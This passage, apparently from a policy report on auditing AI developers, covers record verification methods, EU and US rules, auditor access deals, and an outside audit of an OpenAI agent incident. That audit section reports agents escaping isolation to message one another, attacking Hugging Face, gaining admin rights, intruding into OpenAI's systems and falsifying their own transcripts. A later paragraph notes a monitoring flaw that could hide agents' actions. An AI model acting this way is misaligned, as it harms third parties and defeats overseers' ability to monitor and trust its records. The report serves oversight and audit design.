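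Answers that vary from run to run would be a problem in Cankaya's sealed room, because the two computers can release a result only if their answers match. The parties could get matching answers by running the same published model on both computers, with settings that make its output exactly repeatable, but a weakness in that model would then affect both computers.

### How the four methods suit each record

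| Record | Trusted cluster | Confidential computing | Comparison of two examinations | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Searches the data and tests the code; people can read it there | Searches the data with an approved program | Searches the data twice; borderline judgements may not match | Can prove totals and searches, at a high cost for large datasets; cannot judge the purpose of code |
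| Weights | Allows any evaluation, but the weights have to leave the developer's building | Evaluates the model where it is, if the hardware can hold it | Evaluates the model in the developer's building, with exactly repeatable settings | Can prove a score on a fixed test, for a whole-number version of the model |
| Training transcript | Reruns segments, with about 1,000 chips for 12 days in the example | Reruns segments, but needs many chips with this feature | Reruns segments twice, so it needs twice the chips | Has covered single steps of adapter training; frontier runs remain a proposal |
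| Inference plan | Reviews secret prompts and code before service starts | Shows which model and software a machine has loaded | Compares the plan with sampled traffic | Can prove that an answer came from the committed model |
| Inference logs | Reruns and screens samples, but users' conversations have to leave the building | Reruns and screens samples where they are | Reruns and screens samples with little computing | Can prove a sample of short exchanges, if the developer serves the whole-number model |

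## Which records do outside auditors get today?

Outside auditors of AI developers mostly work from documents the developer wrote or records it selected, and they largely take its word that these are genuine. European law requires some of the documents. In 2026, voluntary agreements also gave a few auditors access to internal models, training data and logs.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or policing. The maker of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and the maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, half as long as rule 3 requires. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as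 late as December 2027 for many uses.

The Act largely lets the maker decide what a log contains. It sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems' logs have to show when each use happened, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. A hiring system could probably comply with a log that lacks the details an auditor needs to rerun a decision.

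Outsiders check only some of these documents. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that independent organisations called notified bodies examine the technical documentation, risk management procedures and test results, mainly for biometric systems. Makers of most other high-risk systems assess themselves. The paper adds that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming.

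The Act also has no standard format for evidence. According to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, most teams write risk registers and slides by hand, separately from the code that trains the model, so the evidence can be six months old when an auditor asks for it. One of these researchers works for the company that develops the toolkit they propose as a remedy.

The example developer would come under the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It would have to document the model's design and size, training process, data sources and amount of computation, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these rules, includes a standard form. Companies that sign the code promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release and to protect the information from unintended alterations.

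A regulator could use the form to estimate the size of the run for rule 1, but could not test rule 2, because the form describes the data by type and source instead of listing every file. The code also doesn't require developers to send anyone hashes of the underlying records, so the regulator starts with the developer's own description.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to test whether that description is true, though the Act does not require routine tests. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through an interface or inspect its source code, with help from independent experts. A company that gives false information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

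### American laws and the White House Accord

US state laws give outsiders less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not apply to the example run. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years.

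SB 53 requires these developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. False statements about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not provide for anyone to check the published reports against training transcripts or logs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require an outside audit either. The bill that passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

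Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

For now, the main national commitment is the voluntary accord of September 2026, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for carrying it out, as CNA (2026) reported:

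- By December 31, 2026, as well as hiring its external auditor, each company is to form an internal team and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are to be in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by then.

The controls are supposed to detect models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones specifies which records the auditor will receive or how to test them.

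### Auditors inside the companies

Outside auditors' access has widened quickly. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using drafts of the report and unpublished evidence that the company supplied in writing and in conversation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

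In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

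OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But each assessor gets only what its own assignment requires. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in detail:

| Assessor | Records and systems | Limits on access | Publication |
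|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the risk assessment teams see them | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect |
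| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from one reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run | Reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests of their alignment (whether they behave as intended), the results and safety documents | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
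| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Few details published | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

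Under the example agreement, Anthropic's exclusion of customer data would prevent an auditor from sampling the main inference log under rule 3. If the excluded "model architecture" included the number of weights, the auditor could not do the arithmetic for rule 1 either. But six people who can look around a company's systems may find a project that nobody mentioned, which a prepared folder of documents would not reveal.

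None of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

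Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. For example, if an engineer told Apollo about an undeclared training run and OpenAI did not confirm it, Apollo could use the tip to investigate but might be unable to tell the public about the run until it found other evidence.

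### An audit of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received and how they tested it.

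The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and question staff. Their main evidence was a set of agent transcripts, which are inference logs that also contain each agent's reasoning and actions. They also had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

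OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more at the researchers' request. It selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

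For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers already had some of these. They sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity itself.

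Without this completeness check, the researchers would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the evidence, even if nobody had tried to hide the rest. The check worked because the message board was separate from the transcripts, just as hashes of a data centre's traffic would be separate from its inference log. But it could not find agents that communicated only in other ways. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store, but the researchers did not examine this figure closely. Agents had also shared some files outside the store.

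The researchers had weaker evidence of integrity. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no signs of redaction. But in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had tampered with the record, so the log showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They had missed this tampering in an earlier search for deception and found it only after a follow-up, and they could not rule out subtler cases. Nightly hashes would not have exposed this tampering, because the entries were already false when the system logged them.

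The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so they could test the method.

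The researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 25 years to finish. The researchers therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive people. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then read selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided the computing free. It was worth about $400,000, which alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire level 1 audit.

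The AI analysts were unreliable. One missed a lot of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

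Several questions remained open:

- The researchers could not test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Nobody outside could rerun its logged answers or see how it behaved in other situations.
- They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the message boards that agents had used during training since May.
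- They had to rely on OpenAI's statement that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the period between June 26 and July 6.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), also covers the events before and after the attack. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

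Auditors have also begun to test the systems that monitor AI agents. During a pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. According to METR, one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

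### How far trust can go

Access based on trust is fast. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work on its premises that evening, and their report was public four weeks later. No one had to build a trusted cluster or inspect any chips first. A company may also share more with people it trusts than with an adversary, and it can let them follow up on unexpected findings. When the first set of transcripts was found to be incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them far more data.

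Talking with staff gives auditors context that the records lack. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine people at OpenAI, who explained how the company had put the datasets together. An auditor who received the same files but could not talk to staff might have misread them.

But the developer controls what the auditor sees and whether there is another audit. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the report could not be called independent because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's own version.

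Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the November agreements, objecting that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the assessments as a first step but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

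These objections matter most when a developer has something to hide. With today's access, auditors can find mistakes, careless practices and problems that the company itself wants to understand. This access probably falls between levels 1 and 2 on the scale by Brundage and colleagues, which is too low to expose a training run that the developer hid.

### The five records today

| Record | Do outsiders see it? | Does anyone outside check integrity? | Does anyone outside check completeness? |
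|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | In part: EU regulators can request a description of the design, data and computation, usually after training | Not routinely; the Commission can investigate | Not routinely |
| Weights | Some assessors can test selected models and checkpoints | The published terms include no comparison with the hash of the model in use | No; at OpenAI, the company selects the models |
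| Training transcript | In part: Apollo sees selected data and checkpoints, and METR sees samples from one run at OpenAI | The published terms include no reruns of training segments | No; the terms include no compute accounting to reveal other runs |
| Inference plan | In part: safety documents and descriptions of intended use | Not routinely; the published terms include no signed statements of what each machine has loaded | Not routinely |
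| Inference logs | Some internal logs; Anthropic keeps customer data off limits | METR and Redwood looked for tampering in the July transcripts, without reruns | METR and Redwood did so once, by tracing 100 random messages to their authors |
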